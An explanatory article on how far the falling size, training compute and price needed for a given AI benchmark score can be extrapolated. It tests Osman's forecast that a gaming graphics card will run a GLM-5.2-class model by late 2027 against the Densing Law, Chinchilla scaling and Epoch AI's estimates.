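# Forecasting from the shrinkage of AI models: how far past efficiency trends can be extrapolated

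## What is being claimed when people say that AI models are shrinking?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Since about 2023, developers have repeatedly released models that match the test scores of earlier models many times their size. Forecasters extend that trend to estimate when ordinary hardware will do what now takes a server. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Ahmad Osman (2026) predicted that within roughly 18 months, by late 2027, a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes (GB) of memory, would run the equivalent of GLM-5.2. At the time, GLM-5.2 was among the strongest models anyone could download, and running it took a special workstation or a server with eight professional graphics cards.

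Osman spoke at the World's Fair, a conference that AI Engineer (2026) held in San Francisco from June 28 to July 2, and called his estimate conservative. He runs Osmantic, which helps people and firms run AI on their own hardware, so the forecast suits his business.

When people say that AI models are shrinking, they mean that the size a model needs to reach a given, already achieved score falls over time. They expect some developer to train a new, much smaller model that does as well as GLM-5.2, not to fit GLM-5.2 itself onto the card. The largest models are not getting smaller. According to the GLM-5 Team's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the family grew from 355 billion parameters in GLM-4.5 to 744 billion in GLM-5, and GLM-5.2 has kept that size.

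The claim matters for policy as well as for people who run models at home. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that if small models follow closely behind frontier models, whatever frontier models can do will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. Frontier models are those at or near the best measured performance at a given date.

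### Four quantities that can move separately

People who say that models are getting smaller, cheaper or more efficient may mean the number of parameters, the training compute, the computation per answer or the price. These often fall together, but one can fall while another doesn't.

Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Training sets their values. To run the model, a computer then has to hold all of them in memory, which makes the memory requirement a matter of multiplication:

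memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish models with each parameter stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that precision, a model of 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB, almost twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which introduces some rounding error. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model takes up 15 GB and leaves 17 GB of the card's memory free. The model needs some of that memory for a record of the text it has processed so far, which grows with the length of the text. A top gaming card of 2025 therefore holds a model of at most about 40 billion parameters in practice, although 64 billion would fill its memory exactly at 4 bits. GLM-5.2 takes up 1,488 GB at 16 bits and 372 GB at 4 bits, nearly twelve times the memory of the card in Osman's forecast.

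Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A standard approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers perform this computation once. The figure can understate the compute behind a small model, because many small models owe part of their quality to distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model's figure doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

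Computation per answer is needed every time somebody uses the model. It is roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. In a "dense" model, every parameter is active. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks, so the active parameters are a small share of the total, though the computer must still store all the parameters. A model with half the active parameters uses twice the computation if it writes four times as many tokens of reasoning before it answers.

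Price is what a provider charges, usually per million tokens. It follows computation only loosely, because hardware costs, competition and profit margins also affect it. Someone who runs a model on a graphics card at home pays for the card and the electricity, not per token.

Two of these quantities move in opposite directions between two models in Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba Cloud claims that Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model, surpasses the much larger mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on all major coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. The two scores below are Alibaba's own, as reported in The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks*. The memory and operation counts follow from the rules above.

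| | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-27B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 397 billion | 27 billion | 14.7 times fewer |
| Memory at 4 bits | about 199 GB | 13.5 GB | 14.7 times less |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 27 billion | 1.6 times more |
| Operations per token | about 34 billion | about 54 billion | 1.6 times more |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) | 76.2 | 77.2 | 1.0 point higher |
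| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work on a computer's command line) | 52.5 | 59.3 | 6.8 points higher |

The newer model fits on one gaming card, while the older one is far too large to. This is a fifteenfold improvement in memory, but the newer model needs somewhat more computation for every token it produces. A larger model can also take less compute to train. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion stored parameters and the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, yet Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 used a tenth of the training compute.

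In the table, a one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to five of 500 tasks, which is close to a tie. The larger Qwen model still wins on several tests of knowledge and reasoning, according to the published write-up of Osman's talk. A claim that one model "matches" another is always about some test, and Osman named none for his forecast. His phrase "GLM-5.2 class" could mean 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 or 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, both reported by the GLM-5 Team. It could also mean equal usefulness in daily work, which is harder to reach and to check.

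### The scaling law behind the trade-offs

Why can a smaller model equal a larger one at all? Much of the reasoning on this point starts from a formula in Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

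L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over a large amount of text. N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are positive constants estimated from the training runs.

E is the lowest loss any model could reach, because text is not fully predictable, even for someone who knows everything about how people write. A/N^α is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the penalty for a limited amount of training text, and it shrinks as the model trains on more text. Researchers still use the formula in this form. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five constants and uses the same approximation for training compute, 6 × N × D.

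Because the two penalties add up, a developer can reduce N without changing the loss by increasing D enough to offset the larger first penalty. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla has 2.5 times fewer parameters than GPT-3 and therefore uses less computation per token, but its training compute was nearly double, at about 5.9 × 10^23 operations compared with about 3.2 × 10^23.

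Chinchilla's designers wanted the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. A developer who expects millions of users, or who wants to fit a model onto a phone, has reason to train an even smaller model on even more text. This is called overtraining. The developer spends more on training than is needed to reach the same loss, but recovers the money later because each answer costs less to produce.

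The formula also puts a limit on the exchange. Suppose the supply of text were endless. The data penalty would vanish, the loss would settle at E + A/N^α, and no further training would lower it. Solving for N gives the smallest model that can approach a target loss L:

N_min = (A/(L − E))^(1/α)

Below this size no amount of data is enough, and just above it the amount needed is enormous. So if the constants never changed, models of a given quality would shrink for a while and then stop. But the constants depend on the architecture and the mixture of training text. When developers find a better design or cleaner data, the constants change and the smallest possible size falls. A long-running decline in size requires such improvements, and the formula doesn't predict how fast they will arrive.

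The formula predicts loss, so forecasting abilities requires a further step from loss to test scores. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. They are little better than guessing while loss is high, climb quickly over a middle range, and flatten out near the top. A modest reduction in loss may therefore change a benchmark score a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where the model is on the curve.

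### From a halving time to a yearly factor

Writers on this subject usually express the speed of the trend as a halving time, the time in which the size, compute or price needed for a fixed score falls by half. If the halving time is h months, then over t months the requirement falls by a factor of

2^(t/h)

Osman bases his forecast on one such figure. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the number of parameters needed for a given score on five benchmarks halves about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University, in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, gives 3.5 months for the later journal version. With h = 3.5, the number of parameters needed falls by a factor of about 11 in one year (2^(12/3.5)) and about 116 in two (2^(24/3.5)). At that pace, a score that takes 100 billion parameters today would take fewer than one billion in two years.

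Small differences in the halving time lead to large differences over two years. A halving time of 3.3 months instead of 3.5 gives a two-year factor of about 155 instead of 116. A halving time of 7 months would give a factor of only about 11, because doubling the halving time reduces the factor to its square root. Anyone who extrapolates over two years needs to know the halving time rather precisely or state the result as a wide range.

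The formula can also be rearranged to give the halving time. If the requirement has fallen by a factor F in t months, the halving time is t divided by the base-2 logarithm of F. Osman says in his talk that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from March 2026 is better than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from the summer of 2024. That is a factor of 15 in about 21 months, which gives a halving time of 5.4 months, or somewhat less if the newer model is clearly better and not merely equal. He also says that Qwen3.6-27B beat the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model within two or three months. That is nearly the same factor, and it gives a halving time of two to three weeks.

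The latter figure is not a credible rate of progress. Much of the drop comes from counting all the stored parameters of the older model, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small fraction of them for any one token. The newer model has more active parameters. A single pair of models is poor evidence for a trend because whoever makes the comparison chooses the pair. Fits across many models over several years are better evidence, though they also depend on which parameters are counted and which tests are used.

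### Matching today's frontier and matching tomorrow's

Two predictions are easy to confuse. One is that a small model will someday match a large model that exists today. The other is that small models will come to match the large models of their own day. Osman predicts only the first. He says "There will always be a gap" between frontier models and the ones people can run themselves, though he expects it to shrink.

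Halving times bear on the prediction about today's models because researchers measure them by fixing a score that some model has already reached and finding how small a later model can be and still reach it. In the other prediction, the score to match rises over time, partly because developers build larger models and partly because better methods help large models as well as small ones. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 both have 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, but GLM-5.1 scored 62.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 81.0. A small model that matched GLM-5.1's score would still be 19 points behind GLM-5.2.

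Small models trail frontier models by a lag, the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and a small model reaching it. If F(t) is the best score of any model at time t and the lag is a steady k months, the best score of small models at time t is F(t − k). They will then match today's frontier k months from now, but they will match the frontier of their own day only if k falls to zero or the frontier stops improving. Epoch AI put the lag for models that run on one consumer graphics card at a year or less on several measures. If the lag is exactly twelve months, the small models of late 2027 will equal the frontier models of late 2026 and still trail those of late 2027 by twelve months. The gap in ability could even grow during that time, if the frontier improves more in the year to late 2027 than in the year before.

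On some tests, both predictions can seem to come true at once. A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly every question correctly. The top models' scores then have almost no room to rise, so small models catch up on that benchmark even if large models are still far ahead on harder work.

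## How fast has the size needed for a given test score fallen?

Osman's forecast uses a halving time of 3.3 months, which comes from a study of 29 models. Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest published the study in December 2024. They named their result the Densing Law after Moore's law, the observation that the number of circuits on a chip grows exponentially.

It is hard to compare the efficiency of models that differ in both size and score. If one model has twice the parameters of another and scores five points higher, it isn't obvious which performs better for its size. Xiao and colleagues trained a family of reference models in a uniform way and used them to convert scores into parameter counts. They define a model's capability density (which they first called capacity density) as the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach the same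 score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A model with a density of 3 scores as well as a reference model three times its size.

### From a test score to an effective size

Xiao and colleagues trained reference models in six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on the text they had used for a model of their own, MiniCPM-3-4B. Each size received between 10 and 60 training tokens per parameter. They then measured the loss of these models on the test questions themselves, meaning how badly a model predicts a worked answer when it has the question in front of it. Most tests come without worked answers, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote them. The losses gave the first curve:

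L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

This is the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues without the constant E, and with new values for the other constants.

The second curve leads from loss to score. Most of the reference models are so small that they score no better than guessing, and therefore can't show how scores rise as loss falls. Xiao and colleagues brought in well-trained open models for this step, and fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to those below 4 billion parameters:

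S = c/(1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

Here d is the score expected from guessing, c + d is the highest possible score, l is the loss at which the score is halfway between those two, and γ sets the steepness of the curve. γ is negative because scores rise as loss falls. The fit excluded two models with tens of billions of parameters, and the curve predicted both models' scores well from their losses.

With both curves in hand, they could work backwards from any model's score S to a loss L̂, and from that loss to an effective size N̂:

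L̂ = l − (1/γ) × ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

N̂ = ((L̂ − bD₀^(−β))/a)^(−1/α)

The density is N̂/N. Loss depends on the amount of training text as well as on model size, so they had to fix an amount of text for the hypothetical reference model. They chose D₀ = 1 trillion tokens.

Suppose a model with 4 billion parameters scores 70% on a test with four options per question. With N in billions and D in trillions, let a = 0.55, b = 0.2, α = β = 0.3, c = 0.75, d = 0.25, l = 0.5 and γ = −10. These constants are round numbers for illustration, not the study's values.

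1. The score is 0.45 above guessing, so c/(S − d) − 1 = 0.75/0.45 − 1 = 0.667. Its natural logarithm is −0.405, which gives a loss of 0.5 − 0.041 = 0.459.
2. At one trillion tokens the data penalty is 0.2. That leaves 0.259 for the penalty on size.
3. The effective size is (0.259/0.55)^(−1/0.3), or about 12.2 billion parameters.
4. The density is 12.2/4, or about 3.1.

Xiao and colleagues report a density of about 3 for MiniCPM-3-4B, so a model like the one in the example would have been among the densest they measured.

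### A doubling about every three months

The scores came from five tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, BBH has difficult reasoning puzzles, and MATH has mathematical problems. HumanEval and MBPP require writing short computer programs. All 29 models were open base models, which have not yet been tuned to follow instructions.

Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B from Google and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. (Longer training on cleaner text accounts for much of this, according to Xiao and colleagues.) They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density at each date:

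ln(ρmax) = At + B

where t is the number of days since the release of Llama-1. In the body of the paper A is about 0.0073, so density doubles every ln(2)/0.0073 = 95 days. The paper's opening summary rounds A to 0.007 and gives 3.3 months, which is about 100 days. If the highest density has doubled, a developer who can reach that density at any size needs half the parameters for a given score. This is how a doubling time for density becomes a halving time for size.

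For example, Xiao and colleagues compare Mistral-7B, from September 27, 2023, with their own MiniCPM-1-2.4B, from February 1, 2024. The newer model did about as well or better with roughly 35% of the parameters. Over the 127 days between them, that implies a halving time of 82 days. The fitted line would have predicted about 40% of the parameters, so the decline in this example was slightly faster than the trend.

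The pace changed even within their own data. MMLU was the only test on which they could go back to GPT-3, and there the slope rose from about 0.0048 before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to 0.0073 after it, which shortened the doubling time from 144 days to 95. They attribute the change to larger investments by companies after ChatGPT and to the growing supply of good open models, which let researchers with modest hardware join in. Another possible cause is that MMLU questions had been on the internet longer by then, so more of them may have ended up in training text. Extrapolating the old slope for two years from late 2022 would have predicted a 33-fold gain, while the new slope gives about 205-fold.

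A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models released from February 2023 to April 2025. Tsinghua University gives its doubling time as 3.5 months. This slightly longer doubling time might reflect a larger slowdown toward the end of the period. If density doubled every 95 to 100 days until about September 2024, and every 3.5 months on average over the whole period, then it doubled only every four to five months after that. This is rough arithmetic on two fits that may differ in other ways, and a few different record-setting models could produce the same change.

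### A simpler count on one test

Anyone can check the trend on a single test, without reference models, by tracking the smallest model that scores above a fixed threshold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) did this for a score of 60% on MMLU. The smallest such model was Google's PaLM in 2022, with 540 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini in 2024, with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. Over two years, that is a halving every 3.4 months, almost exactly the Densing Law's rate.

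The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because PaLM was not the smallest model above 60% in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported 67.5% for Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, a few days before Google presented PaLM. Microsoft reports 69% for Phi-3-mini in the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), so comparing it with Chinchilla is nearly fair. From Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, size fell 18-fold in 25 months, halving every 5.9 months. PaLM was very large for what it could do, so starting from it makes later progress look faster.

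The table shows what each of these rates would mean if it continued for two years.

| Basis | Doubling or halving time | Reduction in one year | Reduction in two years | Size that would replace 100 billion parameters after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, body of the paper | 95 days | 14-fold | 205-fold | 0.5 billion |
| Xiao and colleagues, summary | 3.3 months | 12-fold | 155-fold | 0.6 billion |
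| Later version, as Tsinghua University gives it | 3.5 months | 11-fold | 116-fold | 0.9 billion |
| Xiao and colleagues, MMLU before ChatGPT | 144 days | 6-fold | 33-fold | 3 billion |
| Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini on MMLU | 5.9 months | 4-fold | 16-fold | 6 billion |

The first three rows are estimates of the same trend by the same group, yet they differ by a factor of 1.8 after two years. The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 12. The slower rates come from a single test and, in the last row, from a single pair of models, so they don't refute the faster ones, but they do suggest that the true uncertainty is much wider than the gap between 3.3 and 3.5 months.

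### Weak points in the measurement

The fit includes only record-setting models. This suits Osman's prediction, which comes true as soon as a single developer builds a suitable model. But records can only rise or stand still, so a rising line will fit them fairly well whatever produced them. The R² of 0.91 to 0.93 that Xiao and colleagues report (1 would be a perfect fit) is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary data. If developers release ten times as many models, the record will also probably be higher even if the typical model is no better, partly through luck and partly because some training text happens to resemble the tests.

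Some of the record-setters are the group's own MiniCPM models, and the reference models were trained on the same text as one of them. This matters less for the slope A than for the densities themselves. If a different text had made every reference model need twice as many parameters for a given score, all the densities would double, but A would stay the same.

An error in α is more serious because effective size depends on the power −1/α, so the error changes the estimated growth rate. If the true α were 10% higher than the estimate, effective size would grow about 10% more slowly on a logarithmic scale. For record-setters of similar size, the doubling time would rise from 95 days to about 105, and the two-year factor would fall from 205 to about 127. The estimate of α also comes from models with at most 828 million parameters and about 50 billion training tokens. Xiao and colleagues extrapolate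 it to reference models with 1 trillion training tokens and, for the densest models, 12 to 27 billion parameters. That is 20 times as much text and roughly 15 to 30 times as many parameters.

There is also trouble near the top of a test, where the S-shaped curve is almost flat and a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in loss. The constants from the worked example show how quickly this gets out of hand for a model with 4 billion parameters:

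| Score | Effective size | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12.2 billion | 3.1 |
| 71% | 13.2 billion | 3.3 |
| 90% | 196 billion | 49 |
| 91% | 286 billion | 72 |
| 94% | 2.1 trillion | about 510 |
| 95% | 8.8 trillion | about 2,190 |

One extra point on the test raises the effective size by 8% at a score of 70%, but more than quadruples it at 94%. Above about 96.4%, the example has no effective size, because no reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens could score that high, however large. Commenting on the paper by Xiao and colleagues, a reader on the forum LessWrong predicted the same problem for models trained on 18 trillion tokens or more. Longer training does reduce the number of parameters needed for a given score, but as scores approach that ceiling, the formula turns a modest gain from longer training into an enormous gain in density.

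Converting density to size also assumes that models of different sizes have the same density if developers make them by the same process and train them fully. Tsinghua University describes this as the work's core hypothesis. But it conflicts with another suggestion by Xiao and colleagues, that better data and designs work by raising α, because density would then vary with size. If a new method had an α 10% higher than that of the reference models, a model with 40 billion parameters would be about 26% denser than one with 4 billion, ignoring the data penalty.

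Llama-3.1-405B was the largest model measured and among the best open models by score, but smaller models were denser. Xiao and colleagues say this is because developers can't afford to fully optimise the training of very large models. Two of the denser models, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, had effective sizes of only about 27 billion and 12 billion parameters, so the record line is weak evidence of how few parameters could match a model as strong as GLM-5.2.

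Xiao and colleagues left out models tuned to follow instructions, because the tuning data may resemble the test questions and differences in tuning quality would blur the comparison. They also left out long reasoning before an answer, which has since become a main source of ability in mathematics and programming. A small model that reasons at length can look very dense for its parameter count while using a lot of computation. Xiao and colleagues propose that a future version of density compare computation per answer instead of parameters.

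Xiao and colleagues also note on the first page that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. Where they could, they took scores from developers' own technical reports. They acknowledge that some developers train on material resembling the tests or optimise for well-known tests, and that they did not correct for this. They plan to use newly written tests.

### Hardware, prices and compressed models

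Xiao and colleagues derive one corollary by combining the law with progress in hardware. The computing power a given sum buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so they calculate that the effective size of the models a chip of fixed price can run doubles about every 88 days. Hardware contributes little, since density alone doubles in about 100 days by their rounded figure. The calculation covers only computing power, but a model on a home graphics card must first fit into memory.

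Another corollary is that answers of a given quality should become exponentially cheaper. They cite prices for models at least as good as GPT-3.5, which fell 267-fold, from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. Prices fell faster than density grew, which they attribute to better software for running models. Prices are only indirect evidence about size, though, since companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish these models' parameter counts.

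Xiao and colleagues found that four of five small models were less dense than the larger ones from which their developers had derived them, by distillation or by pruning (removing the parts of a network that seem to matter least). Gemma-2-2B was less dense than Gemma-2-27B, and Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B were less dense than Llama-3.1-8B. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which was denser than Gemma-2-27B. If a developer cuts a model to half its size and its effective size falls to a third of what it was, its density falls by a third. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had too little training after the cut.

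This is not strong evidence against distillation. Five models is a small sample, and the one exception was also among the densest models in the whole study. The comparison also left out models of the same size trained without a larger model's help. A distilled model could be less dense than its original and still be better than anything its developer could have trained from scratch at that size.

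### Evidence since April 2025

Neither version of the study goes past April 2025, and the five tests date from 2022 or earlier. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* extends to May 2026 and uses a newer measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. The best score of a model that runs on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months, which is a doubling every 10.7 months.

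That number can't be compared directly with the 3.5 months, because it measures how fast the score rises on one kind of machine, while the Densing Law measures how fast the size needed for a given score falls. Converting one into the other would require knowing how many parameters a reference model needs to score 10 and to score 47. The score also can't keep doubling, since it is capped at 100 and 47 leaves room for only one more doubling. The laptop figures do show that models for a single personal machine kept improving well after the density data end. The improvement doesn't extend to everything a model can do, though. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found no measurable gain over time in how well models of a given size recall rare facts.

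Xiao and colleagues expect their law to remain valid "for a considerable period", mainly because better models bring economic benefits, which attract investment in the people and experiments that raise density. They add that models might one day speed up the process by doing research on their own, and that testers will need new tests as models master the existing ones. This is a fair argument that developers will keep trying to raise density. However, they don't estimate how much a further billion dollars would raise it, and they give no upper limit on density, although the scaling formula implies one for any fixed design and training text.

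## How fast have the training compute and the price of a given capability fallen?

Published estimates of how fast the training compute or price of a fixed level of capability falls range from less than twofold to more than a hundredfold a year. Over two years, a twofold yearly fall compounds to a factor of 4 and a hundredfold fall to a factor of 10,000, so a forecaster can't just pick a figure from the middle. Much of the spread comes from researchers measuring different things. Some count training operations, while others track the dollars a user pays per token or per finished task. Some follow the best models at each date, while others follow the cheapest model above a fixed score. The estimates also cover different periods, and prices have tended to fall in bursts.

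### Training compute on a common scale

For some time, the usual estimate was that the training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reached this figure by studying models from 2012 to 2023. It covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since improved models a great deal through the training that follows, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest.

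A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff that Google DeepMind paid for. Most tests saturate within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. Ho and colleagues therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They assume that model m scores on test b

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

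C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. The slope α_b is large if the questions on a test are about equally hard, so that a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. A model scores 50% if its capability equals the test's difficulty, and 88% if its capability is one unit higher and the slope is 2. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4 from March 2023 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

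To get from capability to compute, Ho and colleagues use a straight line in the logarithm of training compute F:

C_m = k × ln(F_m) + b

The constant k measures how much capability rises with extra compute when the training method stays the same. The term b represents the quality of that method, including the data. When b rises by Δb in a year, a developer needs e^(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same capability.

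Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate k within families of models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of each date. The yearly factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

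Twelve models are a thin basis for a number that sits in an exponent. Each family gives its own answer:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

This is where the published range of 1 to 50 comes from. The LLaMA 3.1 models gained less from extra compute than the older families did, which raises the formula's estimate of how much of the general progress came from better methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why that family differs, and they trust its result less.

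Other choices also change the estimate. If they follow the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central figure rises to 9. If they estimate k from every model with known training compute, the figure for the most capable models falls to 2.7. They expect this second estimate to be too low, because it attributes some of the progress in methods to compute.

The main estimate also excludes distilled models, because part of the compute behind such a model went into training its teacher. This is an odd choice for forecasting small models, since a strong teacher is one reason others can catch up using less compute. But the exclusion made little difference here, as the central estimate was about 5 with distilled models included.

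Ho and colleagues checked the result without using k. They took a narrow band of capability, 0.3 units wide, and found the first model in it with a known training compute. Then they found each later model in the band that had used less compute than any before it, and fitted a line through these records. They repeated this for ten bands. The yearly fall in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

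The two highest results, 300 and 400, come from bands that overlap by two thirds, so they are hardly separate evidence. The width of the bands may also inflate the figures. With k at 0.168, a model at the top of a band takes about six times as much compute as one at the bottom, using the same methods. A later, weaker model can therefore be counted as matching an earlier, stronger one in the same band with less compute, even if methods have not improved.

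This kind of estimate can mislead when the interval is short. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The gap was that large because xAI had used a lot of compute. Ho and colleagues point out that treating it as a monthly trend would imply a 5^12-fold improvement a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

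### The case for 16-fold to 60-fold a year

Ho and colleagues mainly tried to estimate how fast methods improve among the most capable models. A forecast about small models depends more on catch-up progress, the fall over time in the resources needed to reach a capability that already exists. The two rates can differ because a developer who is catching up can learn from a larger model's outputs and already knows that the capability is achievable.

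The direct method gave higher figures on a different dataset in December 2025. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten tests, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), it tracked the smallest training compute that any model had used so far to reach that score. The median fall in this compute across thresholds was 16-fold a year, a halving every three months. An average weighted towards the better-covered thresholds was 57-fold a year, a halving about every two months.

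Two Alibaba models served as a check on the 57-fold trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute, about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B's release. The trend would have predicted about seven months for a reduction of that size.

The results at single thresholds vary much more. At 50 points the yearly factor was 2, based on two models released five weeks apart. At 45 points it was almost 30,000, because the trend line starts with Grok 3, another xAI model with very high training compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less. Critics argued that the whole result depended on such inefficient starting models, especially Grok 3 and Llama-3.1-405B. A rerun without those two models left the median at 16 and lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44, and the most persistent critic withdrew the objection.

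Another objection has held up better. The method's average deserves little confidence, because the method gives 2 for one threshold and 30,000 for the next, and small changes in the data move single results a great deal. The defence was that most of the thresholds still give far more than threefold a year. That is a fair reply to anyone who holds to the old figure, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 10 and 60.

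Several features of the data push the estimate upward:

- Later models are more likely to have been tuned to these tests or trained on their questions.
- GPT-4 scored 21.5, yet it counts as the first model above 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, because weaker models from before it lack either a score or a compute estimate. The trend at 5 points thus starts from a model that was far better than it needed to be.
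- The method picks out the lowest compute estimate at each date, so an estimate that is too low by mistake can set the record.
- Recent models often reason at length, which replaces some training compute with computation per answer.

Compute figures are missing for many closed models, which may or may not bias the estimate in the other direction. If OpenAI's o1 reached a score before Grok 3 did, and with less compute, leaving o1 out makes the later fall in compute look steeper than it was.

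The analyst behind the calculation settled on a 20-fold fall in compute per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. The analyst predicted that matching it would take 1.9 × 10^23 operations by the end of September 2026, while the main critic predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall. Checking these forecasts would require scoring new models on the 2025 version of the index, because its tests change over time. The critic added that this way of counting probably overstates catch-up progress, and expected the real rate to be lower than the forecast implies.

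A fall by a factor of roughly 5 to 20 a year seems best supported by both sets of data. Threefold is probably too slow for the period since 2023, and the 60-fold figure depends heavily on a few steep trend lines.

### Price per token and price per test

The largest figures cited are for prices. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's results as a yearly fall of between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the test and the score required.

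Price per token is an awkward measure of the price of a capability, because models differ in how many tokens they need. In the Qwen pair above, Qwen3-30B-A3B cost about as much per token as the older 72-billion-parameter model but wrote many more tokens, so its answers cost more. In a note to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain writes that Epoch AI's earlier results don't account for reasoning models and are probably unusually vulnerable to leaked questions and to developers tuning their models for the tests.

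At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it costs to run a whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's test runs by the lowest price any provider was charging at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted

ln(price of the test run) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂ × t

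The transformation stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. β₂ measures how price changes over time t at a constant score. The main fit includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it comes from only 13 data points, so its 90% interval is wide (0.7 to 32) and includes the possibility that the price rose. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the overall decline as 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

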